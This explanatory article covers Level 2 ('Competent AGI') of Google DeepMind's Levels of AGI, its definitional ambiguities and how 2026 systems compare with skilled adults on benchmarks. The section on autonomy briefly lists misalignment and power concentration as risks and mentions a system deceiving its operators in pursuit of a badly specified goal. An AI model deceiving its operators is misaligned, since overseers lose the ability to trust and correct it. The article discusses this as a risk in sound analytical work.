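# Competent AGI: Level 2 of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

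## What is Competent AGI, and why was the level proposed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks and which humans. Competent AGI is Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 that Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023 to rate progress toward AGI. A system reaches Level 2 when it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, which here means tasks that need no body. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scale. Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs Google DeepMind's research on human-AI interaction, led the work, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was one of the paper's eight authors.

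*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and then to Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Its exact meaning mattered little until language models began to write passable essays and code. By 2023 some researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in the newest models, and others held that AGI had already arrived. In *Levels of AGI*, a short summary of the paper, Morris (2024) guessed that 100 experts asked to define the term would give 100 related but different answers.

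Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions, under which different machines would count as AGI. Some concern what a machine is like, or seems like. Alan Turing's test is whether it can pass for a person in conversation, John Searle's "strong AI" requires a mind, and Gubrud compared the machine with the human brain. Others concern what it can do. Legg and Goertzel required the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, while the roboticist Murray Shanahan required the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. OpenAI's charter requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus required flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's, and one of his proposed tests was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a body. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, suggested giving a system $100,000 and seeing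 whether it could make $1 million. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought the language models of 2023 were already general enough.

A chatbot from that year therefore counted as an AGI under the last of these definitions but was far from one under OpenAI's. Even Legg and Goertzel's wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people it refers to.

### The scale

Morris and colleagues responded by separating performance from generality, which the older definitions tend to conflate. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The table below gives one of their examples for each combination.

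| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
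| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until 2025) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Not yet achieved; also called artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

From Level 2 upward, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is therefore larger than the labels suggest, because the comparison group changes along with the required performance. A system that comfortably outperforms people with no training in a task may still perform worse than the median trained person.

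The rating is also a minimum that must hold across most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a few others.

The table has only two columns for generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), who would replace the two columns with five levels of generality. The objection is strongest just below Level 2. A general model that matches skilled adults on a tenth of cognitive tasks and one that matches them on almost half would both be classed as Emerging AGI, although the second is far closer to the threshold. Morris and colleagues did not define exactly where "most" begins.

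### Six principles and what they mean for Level 2

Behind the table stand six principles that Morris and colleagues think any definition of AGI should satisfy.

Google DeepMind's levels are based on a system's capabilities rather than the processes behind them, so a Level 2 system need not think like a person or be conscious. Level 2 requires both generality and performance. This excludes AlphaFold, which excels at only one task, and a chatbot that will attempt anything but gets too much of it wrong. The levels cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. A system therefore doesn't need a robot body, but it must handle metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help and modelling what others think.

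Another principle is to judge systems by their potential rather than their deployment. A system that demonstrates the required abilities qualifies even if no company ever uses it, since law, ethics or public resistance might keep a capable system off the market. How widely a system is used is therefore not evidence of whether it has reached Level 2.

The tasks should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble things people value in real life, including artistic and social things. High scores on tests chosen because a computer can grade them do not establish Level 2. The last principle is to describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. This approach, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, makes Level 2 one stage among several, with its own uses and risks.

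The principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in its narrow field because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Yet they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produce its best work. They also wanted benchmarks to approximate performance in deployment, which is hard to reconcile with rating a system purely on its potential. Anyone who tests for Level 2 has to decide whether to measure what a model can do for an expert user or for an ordinary one.

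### The rating of September 2023

Morris and colleagues applied the scale to the leading language models of September 2023, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. They rated the models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics (which has since become a strength) and factual accuracy. Because the overall level depends on performance at most tasks, they classed the models as Level 1, Emerging AGI. The models would reach Level 2 once their performance improved on a broader set of tasks.

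This was an informed estimate, because nobody had tested the models and a sample of skilled adults on the same broad set of tasks. The authors called their placement of example systems approximate. In her summary a few months later, Morris rated language models' best performance slightly higher, at Competent or even Expert on some narrow tasks, but left the overall rating unchanged.

They cared about the unevenness of a system's abilities as much as its grade, and proposed that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model, should report the whole mixture of levels. They also worried about the order in which skills arrive, because a system that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Two of the eight authors, Morris and Allan Dafoe, returned to this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*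 (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which describes models that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

### Why Level 2 mattered

Morris and colleagues considered Competent AGI "probably the best catch-all" for existing definitions of AGI. They placed Legg's, Shanahan's and Suleyman's definitions there, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's one level lower, at Emerging AGI. OpenAI's threshold of labor replacement fitted Level 4 better. On this reading, two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may agree on all the facts but have different levels in mind.

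The Competent level matches these earlier definitions only loosely, though. Suleyman's test measures the money a system makes from one open-ended project. Legg's definition refers to what people can typically do and doesn't mention skilled adults. A system could satisfy either and still fall short of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

Google DeepMind itself still uses the term loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), also co-written by Legg, uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI but glosses it as "median human-level", which omits the word "skilled" and, read literally, lowers the threshold. The laboratory's main safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), prepares for much stronger AI at Level 4, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and describes it as plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030.

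Morris and colleagues also singled out Level 2 because, they wrote, reaching it "may precipitate rapid societal change". They offered this forecast as a judgement, without an economic model. It also depends on deployment, since under their fourth principle a system can reach Level 2 without being deployed, and a system nobody deploys would change little.

### One paper, several versions

Morris and colleagues posted the first version of the paper online on November 4, 2023, and had revised it three times by June 2024. In July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it as a position paper, the conference's category for papers that argue for a view (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). In version 5, dated September 24, 2025, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", the word that Shah and colleagues had used that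 April, but kept the threshold at the 99th percentile. The only other change they listed was to the title, which ICML's rules for position papers had forced them to reword.

The table in version 5 still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but that assessment dates from September 2023. It does not cover the reasoning models released over the next two years, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Version 5 is therefore not evidence that Google DeepMind assessed the models of 2025 and found them short of Level 2. In a later opinion from the laboratory, Genewein and colleagues in 2026 described current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

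### What the authors expected at Level 2

Morris and colleagues distinguished a system's capability from its autonomy, the degree to which people let it act by itself. More capable systems "unlock" new ways of working, but people still choose among them and may prefer less autonomy than the technology allows. The researchers paired each degree of autonomy with the level of general AI at which they thought people were likely to adopt it successfully.

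| Autonomy level | Division of work | General AI level at which it becomes likely | Examples of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | None given; narrow AI is enough | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Emerging AGI | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
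| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals | Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads; the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass labor displacement |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

"Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as a system that works alongside people. It predicts that most of the danger at this level will come from malicious or careless use and from the system's errors in carrying out tasks, which should become less of a risk at Level 3. It associates large-scale job loss with Level 3, when AI becomes good enough to replace human labor in more and more industries. It places most of the extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, at Levels 4 and 5.

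The prediction about agents has aged worst. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" gave autonomous personal assistants as its example of the highest degree of autonomy. It marked that degree "not yet unlocked" and predicted that it would probably require a general system at Level 4 or above. In 2026, agents are widely used. Burnell and colleagues treat it as normal that an AI system has tools, acts on its surroundings and may call on other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues list several feats from 2026, including the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also list a run in which AI autonomously found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

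Either general systems have moved up the levels faster than the official ratings suggest, or autonomy needs less all-round ability than Morris and colleagues supposed. The second explanation is simpler, and they partly anticipated it by allowing that a general model with uneven skills might unlock more autonomy for the particular tasks it is good at. Software is one such task. Their full definition of an agent is also stricter than current usage: the system has to act in line with human intentions without continuous oversight, and consult a person when needed. An agent that rewrites a large program overnight may meet that definition for code and nothing else, so the spread of agents does not by itself show whether any system has reached Level 2, let alone Level 4.

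## What would a system have to do to count as Level 2?

Level 2 requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. To rate a system, a tester has to decide who counts as skilled, how many tasks make up "most", and what help the system may have during the test. Morris and colleagues settled some of these questions in 2023, but the ones they left open can change a system's rating.

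### Who are the skilled adults?

Suppose 10% of adults can program, and an AI system programs better than half of those who can. It also outperforms the 90% who can't, so it beats 90% + 5% = 95% of all adults. But it has only just reached the Competent level at programming, because the comparison is only with adults who can program.

If a share *s* of adults has a skill, a system at the median of that group outperforms 1 − *s*/2 of all adults. That is about 50% for a skill that nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation, and 99.5% for a skill that one adult in a hundred has.

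"Better than most people" is therefore a much weaker claim than Level 2. In the programming example, a system could be worse than every programmer, and its developer could still truthfully say it was better than nine people in ten.

The threshold also depends on who counts as skilled. In the only example Morris and colleagues give, writing in English, anyone literate and fluent counts. That is a low bar, since few of those people write for a living. By analogy, skilled programmers would include students and hobbyists. If testers counted only professionals, and these were the best 2% of adults at programming, the threshold would rise from beating 95% of all adults to beating 99%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, likewise finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

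The comparison group also changes with the task. A tester compares the system with programmers on programming, with translators on translation and with bookkeepers on bookkeeping. Nobody belongs to most of these groups. A good nurse who speaks two languages would fall below the skilled median on most cognitive tasks. Level 2 thus requires only the ability of a median skilled adult in each field, but in more fields than any one person can manage. Morris and colleagues accept that people are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly across tasks, so a generally intelligent person would fail their test for Competent AGI.

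Some researchers think the Level 2 bar is too high. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which evaluates AI against a standard psychological catalog of mental abilities, sets its bar at the level of well-educated adults and treats specialist expertise beyond that as a matter for superhuman AI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects instead that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no clear reference point, and that human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks.

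Comparing a system with a separate skilled group for each task partly addresses the second complaint, because someone could at least recruit literate, fluent writers of English and find their median. But no single person matches the combined standard that results. Which baseline is better depends on the purpose. The skilled baseline suits questions about work, since an employer choosing between a model and a translator cares how the model compares with translators. It is less suitable for judging whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence an ordinary person has.

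### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris and colleagues say that a system which passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at a given level can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have that level of generality. But they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They decline to set a number, and mention 90% only as an example of a possible rule.

"Levels of AGI" says that to deny a system a level, it is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do but the system can't adequately perform. The paper leaves open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory.

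A hypothetical system shows how much depends on this. Testers give it 100 cognitive tasks, and it performs at or above the median for skilled adults on 85 of them. One of the other 15 is learning new skills, at which it does worse than most people would.

| Rule | Result for the invented system | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | It passes 85 tasks and needs 51 | Level 2 |
| At least 90% of tasks | It is five tasks short | Below Level 2 |
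| A majority, with metacognitive tasks compulsory | It fails at learning new skills | Below Level 2 |
| A single counterexample is enough to deny the level | People can typically learn new skills and it can't | Below Level 2 |

The rules can still give different ratings after the system improves. If its developers bring five of the other weak tasks up to the skilled median, it passes the 90% rule but still fails the rule that makes learning compulsory. If they fix only learning, it has 86 passes, which satisfies the compulsory rule (assuming it already passed the other metacognitive tasks) but not the 90% rule. Under the counterexample rule, the rating would then depend on the remaining 14 weaknesses. Trouble reading a clock would count against the system, but trouble drafting patents wouldn't, because people can't typically draft patents. That rule refers to people in general, although Level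 2 itself refers to skilled adults.

The statements can be partly reconciled. Morris and colleagues expected that, as testers kept adding tasks, the failures still undiscovered would eventually be too specialized or atypical to matter in practice. On this reading, only failures that matter in practice keep a system from Level 2, though someone still has to decide which ones do. This reading fits "a very high percentage" better than it fits a bare majority, so the invented system would most likely stay at Level 1.

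The counterexample rule, read strictly, would be nearly impossible to satisfy. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of simple, everyday questions, together with a three-week public contest. The contest offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find tasks that the leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Under that reading, one successful entry would disqualify a system. Some definitions do require perfection. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, reserves the term for a system with an "AGI Score" of 100%.

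The case for requiring metacognition is stronger than the case for any particular percentage. Morris and colleagues point out that developers can't optimize a system for every use in advance, so a system that can't learn is general only across the tasks its developers foresaw. A system also needs some awareness of its own limits to know when to ask for help. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that people monitor and correct their own work, as when a student works harder after getting a D on a midterm. This lets them recover from errors that would otherwise compound, even when a machine is better than they are at each step.

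A separate requirement for metacognition might be redundant, but only if the benchmark includes tasks long and messy enough for errors to accumulate. If metacognition is very important, a system without it should fail many of those tasks. On a hundred short, well-defined tasks, the weakness could lower its score by only one point.

The percentage also depends on how testers divide up the work. If 40 of the invented system's 85 passes are varieties of writing and coding, and a different team merges them into 10, the same system passes 55 tasks out of 70, or 79%. This matters for current models because their strengths are clustered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their capabilities "jagged" and notes that this makes them difficult to assess with a single metric.

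### Under what conditions?

A system's level can depend on who writes the prompt. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert at its best, but perhaps only Competent when typical users prompt it. They cited user studies and online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their work. Similarly, a language model near the Level 2 threshold could perform above the median skilled adult when a specialist sets it up, and below that median when a typical customer does.

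Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI tools, and thought the answer might vary by task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a coding system would be compared with programmers who use AI coding assistants, and the threshold would rise whenever those assistants improved. If the programmers used the model being tested, the model alone would have to do as well as the median programmer working with it.

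Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the deployed system performs. They concede that this makes the rating depend on the software around the model, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a memory test on historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Burnell and colleagues say people in the baseline should at least have the same tools.

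The software around a model can greatly affect its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. In that evaluation, the model scored 62.7% with the evaluator's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Whether a system reaches Level 2 can also depend on how its attempts are counted. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results on the same task, especially one with many steps. If a system succeeds on 70% of independent attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. Rojas describes Humanity's First Exam as a test of whether models answer correctly every time. People are inconsistent too, so a fair comparison would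 have to count their attempts in the same way, and the definition of Level 2 doesn't specify how.

### Why there is no official test

Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark should contain but did not propose one, citing the immense complexity and the need to involve other organizations and disciplines. They said it should include tasks in language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills. Existing psychological tests could supply some of these tasks, but only after someone had checked that they were suitable for computers. They suspected that open-ended and interactive tasks, which may need human judges, would reflect real life better than the usual automatic metrics.

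The Google DeepMind researchers wanted the test for these levels to be a "living benchmark". Nobody can list everything a general system might do, so testers would have to keep adding tasks and would need a framework for generating and agreeing on them. Agreeing on tasks is probably harder than generating them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that no institutional procedure governs revisions to the levels or to the choice of benchmarks, and that selection, certification and revision all remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scale. Google DeepMind also builds some of the systems that such a benchmark would rate.

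Part of the benchmark might have to stay private, which would make it harder for outsiders to agree on the tasks. Morris and colleagues leaned toward including dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, because most of them also have good uses. But they worried that a public test would help malicious people optimize for those skills.

### Degrees of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticize the scale for classifying systems only as narrow or general. They call it a valuable starting point but argue that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general the system is. They propose grading generality from 0 to 5 instead.

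| Grade | What the agent can do | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

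The objection is a fair criticism of the table in *Levels of AGI*, but less so of the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues already define generality as a matter of degree, and they ask what proportion of tasks each "level of generality" should require.

The graded scale is most useful at the narrow end, where it separates a Go program from a self-driving car, and less useful near the Level 2 threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same grade, and the next grade up is defined by the word "majority", again with no number. The grades also don't specify how well a system must do a task for it to count, so a tester would still have to add the skilled median as the standard. For systems close to the threshold, reporting the share of tasks passed, with the task list attached, would be more informative than either set of labels.

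### The cognitive framework of 2026

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg, published the laboratory's most detailed plan for measuring progress toward AGI. The plan starts from ten mental abilities rather than jobs or practical tasks. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs such as text or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

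Testers first give the AI system a broad range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people and come in a variety of formats, because a quirk of one format can inflate or depress a score.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each of the ten abilities, the testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile, which should come with estimates of uncertainty. For example, a profile might show a system in the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning.

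Burnell and colleagues found existing benchmarks too patchy for this, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To fill them, Google DeepMind ran a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, from March 17 to April 16, 2026. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to design tests in those four areas and in executive functions. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks and four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

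The framework departs furthest from Level 2 in its human sample. It uses a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma, rather than restricting each comparison to people who have the relevant skill. The researchers wanted to capture the full range of human ability while recognizing that many real situations require knowledge people learn in school.

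The choice between skilled adults and a general sample hardly matters for some abilities. Practically every adult can pay attention or remember a conversation, so the two groups are nearly the same people. The choice matters a great deal for specialist knowledge, and the framework's full list of abilities includes medical, legal and financial knowledge as well as understanding and writing code. If 10% of the sample can program, the median member can't, so a system at the 50th percentile on a programming task may be very poor by a programmer's standards. It would need to reach the 95th percentile of this sample to match the median programmer.

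The framework's breadth requirement is stricter than a simple majority. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system which lags behind people in even one of the ten abilities can't match the generality of human intelligence. Metacognition and learning are therefore effectively compulsory, and the invented system with 85 passes would probably fall short. Few people would pass either. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them (½¹⁰). People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the real figure is higher, but still far below half.

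The framework lists six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others and learning a language, and a simple average could put a system above the median for learning as a whole even if it failed at one of them. Burnell and colleagues mention more sophisticated statistical methods but don't prescribe one. They also say that researchers don't yet know how scores on the ten abilities relate to performance on real tasks, and that tests of these abilities can't replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it.

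The framework therefore fills only part of the gap left in 2023. It provides a way to recruit people, test them under the same conditions as the AI and report uneven results, but no rule for converting a profile into one of the levels. A newer definition from people close to the laboratory doesn't provide one either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute, a platform for debate with Legg among its directors, launched in September with an essay that reserves the term AGI for a machine with every cognitive ability that a human brain has. "Every" is stricter than "most", and the new definition drops the comparison with skilled adults. To test for Level 2 with the methods of Burnell and colleagues, someone would have to add practical tasks, recruit a separate skilled group for each, and commit in advance to the share of tasks that a system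 must pass.

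## How do current systems compare with skilled adults?

By late 2026, AI systems match or beat skilled adults on many tasks whose answers are easy to check. They do worse on some tasks that need judgement or sustained practical work. Few tests report a system's percentile among people with the relevant skill. Most report the share of tasks the system completed, its accuracy compared with a group average, or the time people need for the same work. These figures can still show that a system is above the skilled median if the gap is wide enough.

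### Mathematics and factual accuracy

Morris and colleagues named these as weaknesses in 2023, but mathematics is no longer one of them. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of research-level problems. OpenAI has also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it.

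Neither result comes with a percentile, but that hardly matters here, because the median person with mathematical training can't solve research-level problems. The Navier–Stokes proposal would add little to a rating of Astra, because each rating applies to one system and a different model produced the proof. *A Definition of AGI* had already given GPT-5 full marks in 2025 on ordinary mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus.

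The same assessment was much less favorable on factual accuracy. Despite two years of progress in other areas, GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, the same as GPT-4. The score covers both fluent recall and avoiding invented facts, so it isn't an error rate, and it predates the models of 2026. Astra's newer score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions that it answered with the help of tools, is hard to interpret. A wrong answer may come from bad reasoning instead of a false belief, and few specialists could answer the questions outside their own field.

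To compare a model with the median skilled adult, a tester would need to give the same questions to people who know the subject and count how often the model and the people each say something false instead of admitting ignorance.

### Software and research work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Its researchers test a model on tasks of many lengths and estimate how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks to estimate these horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours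 on a newer and harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't show how the model ranks among programmers, because METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, which leaves out the experts who failed. A model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would match experts if only half of them could finish such a task, but it would be far behind if nine in ten could.

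In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

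Results are least certain for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for these tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In spring 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, and found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. This is close to what Level 2 requires, but only for one kind of work, and the result depends on whom METR recruited.

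Models did worse on METR's tasks involving judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To tell how far the first result puts models below the median skilled adult, we would need to know how many human designs the same staff would consider useful.

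Results from inside AI companies are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

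OpenAI's engineers presumably finish most such tasks, which would put the agents below that group's median on inference code. But those engineers are a small elite among people who can program. The agents could fail most of these tasks and still be better than the median programmer, if that programmer would fail even more of them.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons he extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The extrapolated horizons are estimates rather than METR measurements of the same models, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the direction of the gap matters for Level 2, because Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that resemble what people value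 in real life. A company's own research fits that description better than a self-contained, automatically graded exercise.

### Medical diagnosis

The figures from medicine support a firmer conclusion about the median. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible diagnoses and weigh the cost of each further test. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

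These are averages, but they limit where the median can be. If half of the physicians had matched or beaten the system's 83% on the hard cases, the average would have been at least 41.5%, even if everyone else had scored zero. The average was 36%, so the system was above the median of the physicians tested, assuming they faced cases of similar difficulty. This is less certain for the emergency cases. Half the physicians could have matched the system's 80%, but only if the other half averaged 14% or less, which is unlikely.

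The choice of physicians is the main reason for caution. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports 304 hard cases and 22% accuracy for physicians working without references. He also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this difficult. The physicians in the study were generalists working alone. They have medical skill in the broad sense that Morris and colleagues used for writers of English, but they may not be the right comparison group for rare diseases. The objection applies less to the emergency cases, which are closer to what a generalist sees.

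Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Because MAI-DxO is built for diagnosis, its result supports a narrow rating. However, the general models inside it contributed to that result. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

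### Learning and other metacognitive tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to learning new skills, one of the metacognitive abilities that Morris and colleagues emphasized. It puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions in words, so the system has to work out the goal and how each environment behaves, and plan its actions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person in the human baseline on 96% of the test's levels.

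This comparison suits Level 2 fairly well. Exploring a new game needs no training, so nearly every adult counts as skilled, and the median participant is a reasonable stand-in for the median skilled adult. But the comparison covers only efficiency on one family of puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

The score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software kept Astra's reasoning between requests, which also shows how much Astra's learning depends on memory. A person exploring a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, but Astra lost some of its reasoning with the standard software. Preserving it seems fair if the product people use does the same. Even then, the test covers only learning during a task, while a new employee also has to retain a skill for weeks and apply it to different work.

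A system could master every environment in ARC-AGI-3 and still fail to ask a colleague for help when it should, or state its answers with the wrong level of confidence. These metacognitive skills need their own tests, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in what is available.

### Computer use

Computer use combines vision with long sequences of actions. According to OpenAI results listed by AGI Society, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0 (a computer-use benchmark), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (where an agent works from a command line), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Whether 41.4% is a good score depends on how many of the same tasks skilled office workers would complete.

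### The AGI Score

The AGI Score is a single number meant to summarize a system's whole range of abilities. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues proposed it in *A Definition of AGI* and based it on tests that psychologists developed for people. They divided cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the score.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
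|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, modelling other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
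| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate recall | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, writing, arithmetic and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

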